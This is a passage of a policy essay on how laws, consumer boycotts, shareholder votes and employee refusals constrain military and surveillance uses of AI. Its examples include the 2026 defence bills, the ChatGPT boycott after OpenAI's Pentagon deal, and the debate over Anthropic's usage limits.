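HALO was one of several military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June. The bills matter mainly because their text could be added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Institute for Law & AI counts the Act among Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Much of the AI language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or end a weapon's use of force. The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions, record how those systems select targets and collect reports of failures. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age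 of Military AI* (2026), the draft would also prohibit certain kinds of domestic surveillance, lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed the same three prohibitions, but her version would have let the defence secretary waive the one on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than a human operator. The committee left out the waiver. Slotkin saw the text's inclusion in the basic draft as a sign of bipartisan agreement, Responsible Statecraft reported.

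These are close to Anthropic's two red lines, and a Republican-led committee approved them a few months after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for insisting on its own. But the text is weaker than that suggests. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate" human judgment but has never clearly defined it. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, and the Pentagon office that would check the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The sponsors wanted rapid adoption as well as limits. In their summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) warned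 that moving too slowly could give China and Russia a military advantage.

The bills also focus on the moment when someone uses force, but general-purpose models are mostly used earlier. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said a government version of Grok, xAI's model, contributed to the targeting system that helped direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. A person may have approved every strike, but none of the bills specifies how much time meaningful approval requires or limits how fast a model may suggest targets. An engineer who objects to this use of her model would find little in the bills to stop it.

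The House passed its own, less prescriptive version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that text with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Negotiators from the two chambers normally agree on a compromise for final votes in December or January, and they can drop any of these provisions.

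Three broader proposals have drawn more attention. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Their main provisions cover how companies develop, test and release AI, and do not limit surveillance or targeting by a government customer. MONITOR is also Schiff's bill, but he put his military and surveillance limits in HALO. Even general safety bills have struggled. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two such bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

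### The European exclusion and the talks in Geneva

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, restricts face recognition, and the United States has no equivalent law. The act forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview did. It also forbids police to use live face recognition to identify people in public, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnap victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even for those purposes, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

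But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and their governments wanted to keep that power. An intelligence service may therefore be able to use a camera network in ways that the Act prohibits for the police, though its own country's laws and human rights law still apply. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product, but engineers who object to the military contract cannot rely on the Act to challenge it.

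International law on autonomous weapons has moved slowly. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Before the convention's November 2026 review conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

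The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Delegates agreed that government experts will draft a text during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss chairman called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

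The 98 could make their own treaty. After the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada led willing governments to a separate treaty in 1997. That treaty made the mines disreputable and much rarer, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would help an engineer in Vienna more than one in California, because the United States would probably not join.

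### When the customer writes the law

These gaps have a common cause, and it is the most serious objection to relying on law. A state that regulates military AI is restraining itself, which is not true when it regulates car safety. The agencies that want the technology advise on the bills, interpret the resulting laws and keep much of the evidence secret. The Pentagon demands that companies allow every lawful use of their technology, and its own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. On this view, an engineer who is told to wait for regulation is being told to wait until the customer agrees to limit itself.

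Congress funds the Pentagon and can attach conditions to the money, so the objection is wrong to treat the state as a single actor. In the 1970s, after Senate investigators exposed decades of domestic spying, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a special court's approval for many wiretaps. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal, and within a month Congress had voted to end the programme. This year's defence bill contains limits that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

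Courts can also act when legislatures have not. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software matched him to video of a shoplifter. He sued, and a 2024 settlement bars the department from arresting people based on a face match alone.

These examples show that a state can restrain its own agencies, but that it tends to do so late. The Senate investigation followed decades of abuse, and the phone records programme had been running for more than ten years before it was curbed. Correction this slow is poorly suited to a technology that changes every few months.

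The state has less of a conflict of interest when the customer is a foreign government, and it can use export rules to restrict the seller. Since 2021 European companies have needed a licence to export certain surveillance tools, including unlisted ones if they know the buyer intends to use them for repression. That year the United States also restricted exports to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, after governments had used it against journalists and activists. But Israel's defence ministry had licensed NSO's sales. A government that wants good relations with the buyer may approve a sale that the company's engineers would have refused.

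Export law also developed around goods that cross a border, while a foreign agency can use an AI model over the internet. Existing export rules can still cover that kind of access. In June 2026 the American government used them to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both models for all users. But Just Security found no AI equivalent of American policy on arms transfers, under which officials weigh the risk that a buyer will harm civilians. The publication suggests spyware controls as a possible template.

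### What lawmakers cannot find out for themselves

Face recognition was comparatively easy for outsiders to investigate. In 2018 the ACLU used only an ordinary customer account to run photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Outsiders can't run a similar test on Gemini in a classified network, so legislators who want to regulate it depend on people who have worked with it.

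The phone records case shows that one disclosure can make it possible to challenge surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the people suing could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. That June Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a secret order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. As a Verizon customer, the ACLU could now show that the government had its records, and it brought the case that it won in 2015.

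Most useful disclosures are less dramatic. According to Just Security, the Maven system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Figures like these let a committee write a minimum standard instead of asking for "appropriate" judgment. The committee would also have needed them to judge Slotkin's proposed waiver, which depended on comparing error rates. HALO would have the Pentagon update its procedures so that people who develop its AI can report concerns to oversight officials.

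Engineers who build these systems can also help without revealing secrets. They can read a public bill and tell a senator's staff which products a definition covers, which it misses, and how a customer would get around it. They could catch a mistake like HALO's exemption for systems that are not weapons before it became law.

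## The case for pressure from customers, investors and the labour market

A company can quickly drop a contract that costs more than it earns, while Congress can take years to pass a law. Supporters of market pressure try to raise the cost of such contracts, which doesn't require executives to share their objections or legislators to agree on a text.

Consumers can cut a company's revenue within days by cancelling. Businesses and public bodies can write conditions into their contracts, such as limits on who may search their data. Shareholders can vote for a report that directors would rather not publish, and funds can sell their shares in the hope of making it more expensive for the company to raise money. Candidates who turn down jobs slow work on the next product. All this pressure is stronger when a competitor offers much the same product without the disputed surveillance or military work,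 because leaving is then easy.

### The ChatGPT boycott

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal late on Friday 27 February 2026. The next day, Americans deleted ChatGPT's mobile app almost four times as often as on Friday, according to figures from analytics firm Sensor Tower in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). New American downloads fell by 13 per cent that day and by another 5 per cent on Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775 per cent.

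Claude's American downloads rose at the same time, by 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday. On Saturday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time, according to another analytics firm cited in The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. OpenAI announced its deal only late on Friday, so much of that day's rise probably came from publicity about Anthropic's refusal. The figures cover only one weekend, and downloads don't show how many people switched for good. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

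The boycott's organisers later put participation at more than 2.5 million. That number combined website pledges, social media shares and app usage data, according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, so it is not a count of cancelled subscriptions. A rough calculation shows what the boycott might have cost. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $100 million a year. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. To lose as much revenue as a contract of that size brings in, OpenAI would have to lose this many subscribers for a year:

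$100,000,000 / $240 ≈ 417,000

That is one in six of the claimed boycotters, but only about one in twenty ChatGPT users pays. If the boycotters were typical users, about 125,000 of them were subscribers, whose subscriptions were worth $30 million a year. People who join a boycott may be more likely than average to pay, which would raise the loss. Still, the lost subscriptions alone probably did not make the deal unprofitable, especially if OpenAI expected larger contracts to follow.

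OpenAI changed the contract anyway. Within four days, Altman announced new language barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. He also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The clause on bought data addressed the gap in the law that had worried Anthropic, though the word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon some leeway. OpenAI's employees were protesting too, so customer pressure was not the only cause. But OpenAI responded much faster than Google, which took about four months to give way over Project Maven.

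### Ring and Flock

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, agreed in October 2025 to work with Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras to police. The deal would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners for footage. On 8 February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that searches for lost dogs through a neighbourhood's cameras. Many viewers realised that the same network could be used to search for people. Some customers returned their cameras and got refunds, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*. Four days after the advertisement, Ring and Flock cancelled their plan.

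The timing suggests that the backlash caused the cancellation, but neither company has said so. Ring said the integration would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", much like the reason Google gave for leaving the drone contest. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Search Party, the feature customers objected to, had nothing to do with the Flock integration that Ring cancelled. Senator Edward Markey, who had pressed Ring on privacy for years, credited both the backlash and his own oversight for the cancellation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

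Ring gave up little by scrapping the integration, which had never gone live, and the companies had not shared any videos. Ring kept Familiar Faces, a feature that identifies people who come to the door, according to Security Boulevard's *Amazon’s Ring Scraps Law Enforcement Integration Amid Surveillance Conflagrations* (2026).

Flock may be more vulnerable to pressure from its customers. Fortune (2026) reported that some cities have ended their contracts with the company. A city can also make renewal depend on who may search the records, whereas a householder can only return a camera. City councils also answer to the people whose cars the cameras photograph.

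### Capgemini and its American subsidiary

Capgemini, a French technology services company, decided to sell a whole business, though mainly under political pressure. In December 2025 its American subsidiary took on skip tracing (finding people whose whereabouts are unknown) for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A French news outlet drew attention to the $4.8 million contract in January, according to Payment Expert's *Capgemini’s US company’s ICE contracts lead to its sale* (2026). After the shootings in Minneapolis, French lawmakers and the finance minister, Roland Lescure, asked Capgemini to explain the contract (Carrier Management, 2026). On 1 February the company announced that it would sell the subsidiary.

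Capgemini said it was selling the subsidiary because American rules on classified work prevented it from controlling the business properly. That may be true, since its chief executive said he had only recently learned of the contract. But the rules were not new, and Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* (2026) attributes the sale to pressure from the French government. The subsidiary earned only 0.4 per cent of the group's revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so Capgemini could easily afford to lose it.

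A sale does not end the work, because the new owner can keep the staff and the contracts. ICE accounted for about two thirds of the subsidiary's unclassified contract revenue, so a buyer would have little reason to drop it as a client. If the buyer is an American defence contractor, French ministers will have no influence over it.

### What shareholders voted for

Most shareholder resolutions on this subject ask for a report, and directors may ignore even a majority vote. Supporters hope a large minority vote will worry directors, who need shareholders' votes to keep their seats.

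Microsoft is the best test of shareholder pressure because no founder controls its votes. In December 2025, a proposal for a report on its data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records won over 27 per cent. Another, on whether Microsoft's checks prevent customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights, won over 26 per cent, according to GeekWire. Three months earlier, a newspaper investigation had led Microsoft to cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, which was more than the proposals requested. Shareholders will vote on the second proposal again on 8 December 2026. Its backers now hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

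Support at Alphabet has been much lower. A proposal on surveillance and military customers, apparently from 2025, got 4.5 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*. In June 2026 more than 40 investors backed a request for a report on whether weak oversight of customer data could help governments with surveillance and targeting. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Norway's oil fund supported the request against management's wishes. The request got 6 per cent of the vote.

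Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52.7 per cent of Alphabet's votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates outside support by assuming that every Class B vote went against the proposal. Some 744 million of 12.37 billion votes were in favour, and Class B accounts for 8.36 billion:

744 million / (12.37 billion − 8.36 billion) ≈ 18.5 per cent

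So the founders could have blocked the proposal alone, but it would have failed even without their votes. Some investors actively opposed it. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an adviser to Jewish investors, argued that it singled out Israel by focusing on Project Nimbus.

Amazon's shareholders have had fewer chances to vote. In 2025, 11.8 per cent of the shares not held by founders supported an independent review of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks, according to ICCR, a coalition of investors. In 2026 Amazon kept a proposal about its AI sales to Israel and the Department of Homeland Security off the ballot. Federal rules let a company exclude a proposal that resembles earlier ones that received too little support, and a related proposal had won only 16.8 per cent in 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, told Amazon it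 would not object to the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). Five investor groups then urged shareholders to remove four directors.

This channel may soon narrow further. In September 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the federal rule on shareholder proposals, which would leave the matter to state law and companies' own governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' rights to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

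### Norway's oil fund

When a fund sells its shares in a company, another investor buys them, so the company loses no money. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering its share price, which makes new capital more expensive and executives' own shares less valuable. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that this effect is too small to change what companies invest in. Excluding a company may still do some good as a public judgment, particularly when a respected fund does it and explains why.

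Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the world's largest, with investments of about $2 trillion. An independent ethics council investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and the central bank, which manages the fund, decided whether to exclude them. In 2022 the bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance software company, because of the risk that customers would use its products for serious human rights violations. In August 2025 it excluded Caterpillar because Israeli forces used the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property, and the US State Department objected.

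The same reasoning could also have applied to the technology companies that supply the Israeli government. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which were among its largest holdings. The fund could exclude Cognyte with little effect on its portfolio, but excluding those three companies would have changed the nature of the fund.

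The committee reported in October 2026. It recommended letting the fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons, which drew furious criticism (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*). The committee also proposed giving the central bank more responsibility for following up with companies (NHH, 2026, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*). For now the fund mostly has to rely on talking to companies and voting its shares, as it did at Alphabet. A shareholder that will not sell can keep voting, but executives have less reason to fear it.

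### Recruits, and competitors that sell restraint

Some investors also worry about recruitment. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim investment firm, told Nolan that students were pledging not to work for Alphabet and that the company could lose talented staff as a result. In 2024 more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to work for Google or Amazon. Students who pledge give up nothing until one of the companies offers them a job, and nobody has shown that the pledges made hiring harder for either company. A few refusals could still matter if they came from the rare researchers every laboratory wants.

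Anthropic's experience during the ChatGPT boycott suggests that restraint can also attract customers. Claude was a close substitute for ChatGPT that people could install in a minute. But the consumers who rewarded Anthropic were not the ones who had asked it to drop its limits. Amazon's pause on police face recognition, by contrast, affected only customers who wanted the product. Restraint is profitable only if other customers value it and bring in more money than the government would have.

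### Palantir and the government's buying power

Palantir is the strongest evidence that surveillance and military work isn't bad for business. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by 85 per cent to $1.63 billion and its net profit was $871 million, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary*. Roughly half its revenue comes from governments, but its sales to businesses have grown too, which would be hard to explain if many corporate customers objected to its work for ICE or the military.

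Investors have put pressure on Palantir. New York City's comptroller, who advises pension funds with about $311 billion in assets, asked for an independent review of Palantir's work for Homeland Security and ICE. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its shares. In June 2026 a Catholic congregation, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, asked shareholders to support a human rights assessment of the company's products. The proposal received 13 per cent of all votes but 56 per cent of those not held by insiders, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), a group that supported it. The second figure is correct only if every insider voted with management.

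A special class of shares gives three Palantir founders, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, just under half of the voting power. Unlike at Alphabet, founder control seems to have decided the result. Palantir has refused to carry out the assessment, and the sisters filed the proposal again in October. But a majority of outside shareholders may want a report without wanting Palantir to give up the contracts that make its shares valuable.

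Government contracts have also become much larger since Google gave up Maven. In 2022 the Pentagon divided cloud work worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Objectors therefore have to threaten much more revenue to outweigh a contract than they did in 2018.

Project Nimbus's entire reported value of $1.2 billion is about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's revenue for 2025 alone, so Google could afford to drop the contract. But executives must also consider future customers. Pentagon officials still distrusted Google in 2026 because it had left Maven, and other governments might avoid a supplier that had abandoned another government.

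A dissatisfied consumer can only stop buying, but a government can also threaten a company's sales to other customers. The Pentagon's supply chain risk label, for example, put Anthropic's commercial sales at risk as well. A company comparing the losses from a boycott with the value of a government contract must therefore also consider possible government retaliation.

### When buyers cannot see the work

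Customers reacted to Ring because they saw its product on television and had its cameras on their front doors. Capgemini's critics could find its ICE contract in public records. The public may learn that a classified contract exists, but not what the agency does with the product.

The supplier may not know how its technology is used either. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the Alphabet campaign, told Nolan that investors want to know whether Google can see how governments use its technology and whether it would intervene against misuse. Palantir says confidentiality agreements prevent it from carrying out the assessment the sisters want. According to a shareholder proposal in PRI's database, journalists found that Amazon's Nimbus contract forbids it to suspend or restrict Israel's use, even if Israel breaks Amazon's terms of service. If so, a boycott could persuade Amazon's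 executives and still leave them unable to act without breaching the contract.

Buyers and investors have the best chance of influencing classified work before a company signs or renews a contract. They can ask whether the company can detect misuse, whether it may suspend service, and who decides. The company can answer these questions without revealing any military operation. Investors could also ask for a review by someone with a security clearance, who would publish the conclusions but not the evidence.

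Market pressure risks encouraging secrecy. OpenAI published part of its contract, and critics used the wording against it. Companies that disclosed less gave their customers less to object to. If customers punish only the contracts they can read, companies will publish fewer of them. To prevent this, customers would have to treat a supplier's refusal to disclose its terms as a reason to buy elsewhere.

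## The view that employees should not decide

Petitions, resignations and boycotts can obstruct what an elected government has lawfully decided to do. Many officials and defence executives think private people should not have that power. Some appeal to democracy and some to what citizens owe their country. Others warn that if careful companies turn down military work, careless companies or hostile states will do it instead.

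### Elected governments and unelected suppliers

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, made the democratic argument to reporters in February 2026. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He would not let a company impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". In a harsher statement, reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

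Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, has argued this at more length. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his warning about "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Luckey thinks even a harmless-looking contract term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, gives the supplier power, because a supplier that enforces it gets a say in who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. He also told Axios that such terms would create a "patchwork", with planners having to check one operation against five companies' limits (*Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026).

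Another argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei or an engineer at Google. Engineers rarely see the intelligence behind a military decision, and their politics are not typical of the country. The Atlantic Council noted that 95 per cent of technology employees' political donations in the 2016 presidential race went to Hillary Clinton. Elected governments also reach different decisions for their own reasons. San Francisco banned police face recognition, while New Orleans relaxed its ban when violent crime rose. If the suppliers' staff had settled the question, neither city's voters would have had a choice. People who like the idea of an engineers' veto might object to it if the engineers wanted harsher policing than voters do.

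### Refusing to build and controlling the use

In 2018, Amazon employees who objected to its sales of face recognition wrote to Jeff Bezos demanding "a choice in what we build" and "a say in how it is used". The democratic argument is much stronger against the second demand, because a say in how the police use face recognition would give employees some control over policing. If employees only refuse to build it, the police can still buy it elsewhere.

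In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) relies on this distinction. Wiblin argues that democracy entitles elected leaders to make decisions about national security but does not oblige anyone to supply labour or products "on terms entirely set by the government". Michael's summary of how laws are made doesn't establish that obligation either, because Congress had not told AI companies to accept every lawful use. That instruction came from a memo by Hegseth, who could have tried to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act but only threatened to.

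Anthropic's position was between refusing and controlling, because it wanted to sell Claude to the military, but on conditions that would apply while the military was using it. Wiblin concedes that a government might reasonably end such a contract and find an easier supplier, but adds that Anthropic could not suddenly have cut the military off under the existing terms.

The distinction no longer holds when nobody else can supply the product. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon was shocked to realise how much it relied on Anthropic. Claude was the first model in the military's most sensitive systems, and Axios reported that officials did not see xAI's Grok as a full substitute. The Pentagon kept using Claude after blacklisting the company, and Michael said it would extend the six-month phase-out if an operation needed it. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw Claude overnight, it could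 have overruled a commander by declining to supply it.

The technology writer Ben Thompson drew a drastic conclusion from this kind of dependence, arguing in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026) that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would "absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Wiblin replies that Thompson may be correctly predicting what powerful states do, but that this does not show they are right to do it. He also doubts that the fear explains this case, because a government that saw AI companies as private nuclear powers would have proposed rules for all of them, rather than punishing one and signing contracts with its competitors.

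By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, so Anthropic's position was no longer unique. Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 had not given it a veto either, because the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. That weakens Luckey's claim that the episode pointed towards a world in which Silicon Valley executives had more power over foreign policy than the president.

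This is awkward for organisers, because the more effective a campaign is, the more it resembles a veto. Employees who leave a project that another company can finish are only declining to take part. If their skills are so scarce that leaving stops the project altogether, they are making policy and owe the public a justification. They can reduce the problem by stating their limits before the contract is signed and giving the customer time to find another supplier. By that standard, Alex Turner's framework for Google, which would have let the company suspend service within 72 hours, would have controlled the customer more than a refusal to sell.

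### When a lawful use is wrong

Michael also thought suppliers did not need to set their own limits because the country already had "a robust set of laws about surveillance". Amodei, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), argued that the technology was outpacing the law and that Congress should set limits. So both men thought Congress should have the final say, but they disagreed about what a supplier may do until Congress acts.

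The disagreement matters because the Pentagon already handles the kind of data that the gap in the law concerns. Michael told Pirate Wires that mass surveillance was "not our business". The same article says the department uses commercially obtained data to build better intelligence profiles, which it describes as understanding how people generally behave. This is very different from tracking dissidents, but a supplier that has agreed to every lawful use cannot object under its contract if the purpose changes.

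Laws can also permit something terrible. In 1942 the US government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. The Census Bureau gave the army counts of where they lived. Congress made it a crime to defy the removal orders, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for doing so. Congress apologised in 1988. A census statistician who had refused to produce those counts would have been right, even though an elected president, Congress and the courts all supported the removal.

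A defender of the Pentagon can reply that everyone who dislikes a policy thinks it is another internment. That is a good reason not to let objectors block whatever they believe is wrong, but a weaker reason to make them do the work. If the statistician had refused, the government could still have asked someone else.

The government was also divided in 2026. Representative George Whitesides wrote to Hegseth that the ultimatum to Anthropic risked "sidestepping Congress's oversight" (Rep. Whitesides's office, 2026). Another letter, from Sen. Markey's office (2026), called the threats a "chilling abuse of government power". Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. The letters and the poll gave Anthropic no legal authority over the Pentagon,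 but they weaken the claim that the company was defying the people.

An article in Small Wars Journal criticises both sides for "regulation by contract", in which procurement officers and companies privately negotiate rules that ought to come from democratic deliberation. On that view, neither Anthropic's founders nor the officials who draft "any lawful use" clauses should write the rules of war.

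### Companies are already in politics

If unelected technologists should stay out of defence policy, the rule ought to cover executives too, which it plainly does not at present. AI companies lobby and spend heavily on political influence. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives, from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. In March 2026 Trae Stephens, another founder of Anduril, published an essay called *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together*. Its introduction includes a complaint about an "unelected tyranny of technologists", but the caption above the introduction has a call for Washington and Silicon Valley to "govern and build together".

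An engineer who keeps quiet therefore leaves the decision not only to voters but also to her company's lobbyists and sales staff, who have an interest in larger contracts. This shows why engineers should be free to speak, but not that they deserve a vote on defence policy, since another unelected influence would not make the existing ones accountable.

### What citizens owe their country's defence

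In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the nation. They reason that the American state paid for much of the research the industry grew from, and that its armed forces protect the people who got rich from it. Yet many of the best engineers, they say, work on advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. Karp and Zamiska separate the decision to fight from the duty to equip those who fight. If a marine asks for a better rifle, or better software, the country should build it, and citizens can go on arguing about whether to send the marine to war. Karp had already written in 2020 that people who send others into danger have "a duty to give them what they need to do their job" (quoted in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American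 War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020).

Karp profits from this conclusion, but that doesn't make it false. It rests on what philosophers call fair play, the idea that people who benefit from an arrangement that places a heavy burden on others should bear their share of it. The burden here is shared very unequally. ExecutiveGov reported that in a survey by the research organisation RAND, almost 20 per cent of software engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 per cent in Silicon Valley. American law has also offered little protection to people who object only to particular wars. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that a conscript could claim conscientious objection only if he opposed all war, not just the one in Vietnam.

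But that ruling was about conscripts, and the United States ended the draft in 1973. Engineers already pay taxes for defence, and a general duty to contribute does not require them to work on any particular project. Someone who secures military hospitals' computers or designs defences against missiles has done her share without building a targeting system. The duty also depends on citizenship, so Sofia Liguori, an Italian who worked for DeepMind in London, had no duty as a citizen to help the Pentagon.

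The comparison with a rifle also fails for some of the disputed uses. A better rifle protects the marine who carries it, but software that profiles Americans from purchased data does not, and it can be used against the citizens whose debate about war Karp and Zamiska want to preserve. Even for weapons, the duty to soldiers can require engineers to refuse to supply a model they know is too unreliable to select targets.

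### Careless builders and rival states

Fortune (2026) noted that Google could defend its Pentagon deal by pointing to other companies that had accepted similar terms. That someone else would have done it is a familiar excuse, but it becomes a serious argument if some companies are more careful than others. Suppose one company's model is more likely than another's to identify that a building on a target list is a school. If the company with the better model withdraws on principle, strikes may kill children who would otherwise have lived.

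This is a good reason for careful people to work on systems where accuracy saves lives. It doesn't apply to surveillance, because a system for tracking political opponents does them more harm when it is accurate. The argument also assumes that the company will stay careful after it signs a contract. Google got its contract by accepting terms that put almost no enforceable limit on use. Its engineers might still build a more reliable model than a competitor's would, but they would have no more control over how the Pentagon used it.

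The other danger is that a hostile state gets ahead. Michael came to see Anthropic's limits as an obstacle to giving armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy, which the military wanted to compete with countries such as China. He said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for that work, according to The Republic. He also asked what a base should do if a swarm of drones arrived faster than people could react. China's engineers cannot publicly petition against their army's contracts. If only American engineers can refuse, their refusals weaken just the side that allows dissent.

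Turner replies that even if the United States would lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons, it would not follow that Google should give the Pentagon everything it demands. Google could allow the uses that help defend democracies and refuse the others, and it could lobby Congress for legal safeguards even if it had to sign. His framework allows automatic missile defence, which covers much of Michael's example. Anthropic took a similar position in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), saying that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from two.

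Mass surveillance of Americans has little to do with China, since it would not help defend against Chinese drones. The rival-state argument applies better to autonomous weapons, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that cannot act alone is then useless. This justifies some of the research that Anthropic's critics want, but not the use of a model that makes too many mistakes.

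Turner's answer has its own weakness, because the Pentagon was not offering to buy the good uses separately, and he admits that it would have rejected his terms. A company that insisted on them might have supplied nothing, not even the missile defence. One company's refusal would barely weaken the country if others could fill the gap. If they could not, the refusal would be dangerous, but it would also give the company real power to bargain for limits. Refusing a particular contract therefore can't be both largely futile and a serious danger to the nation, though critics often claim that refusing is both.

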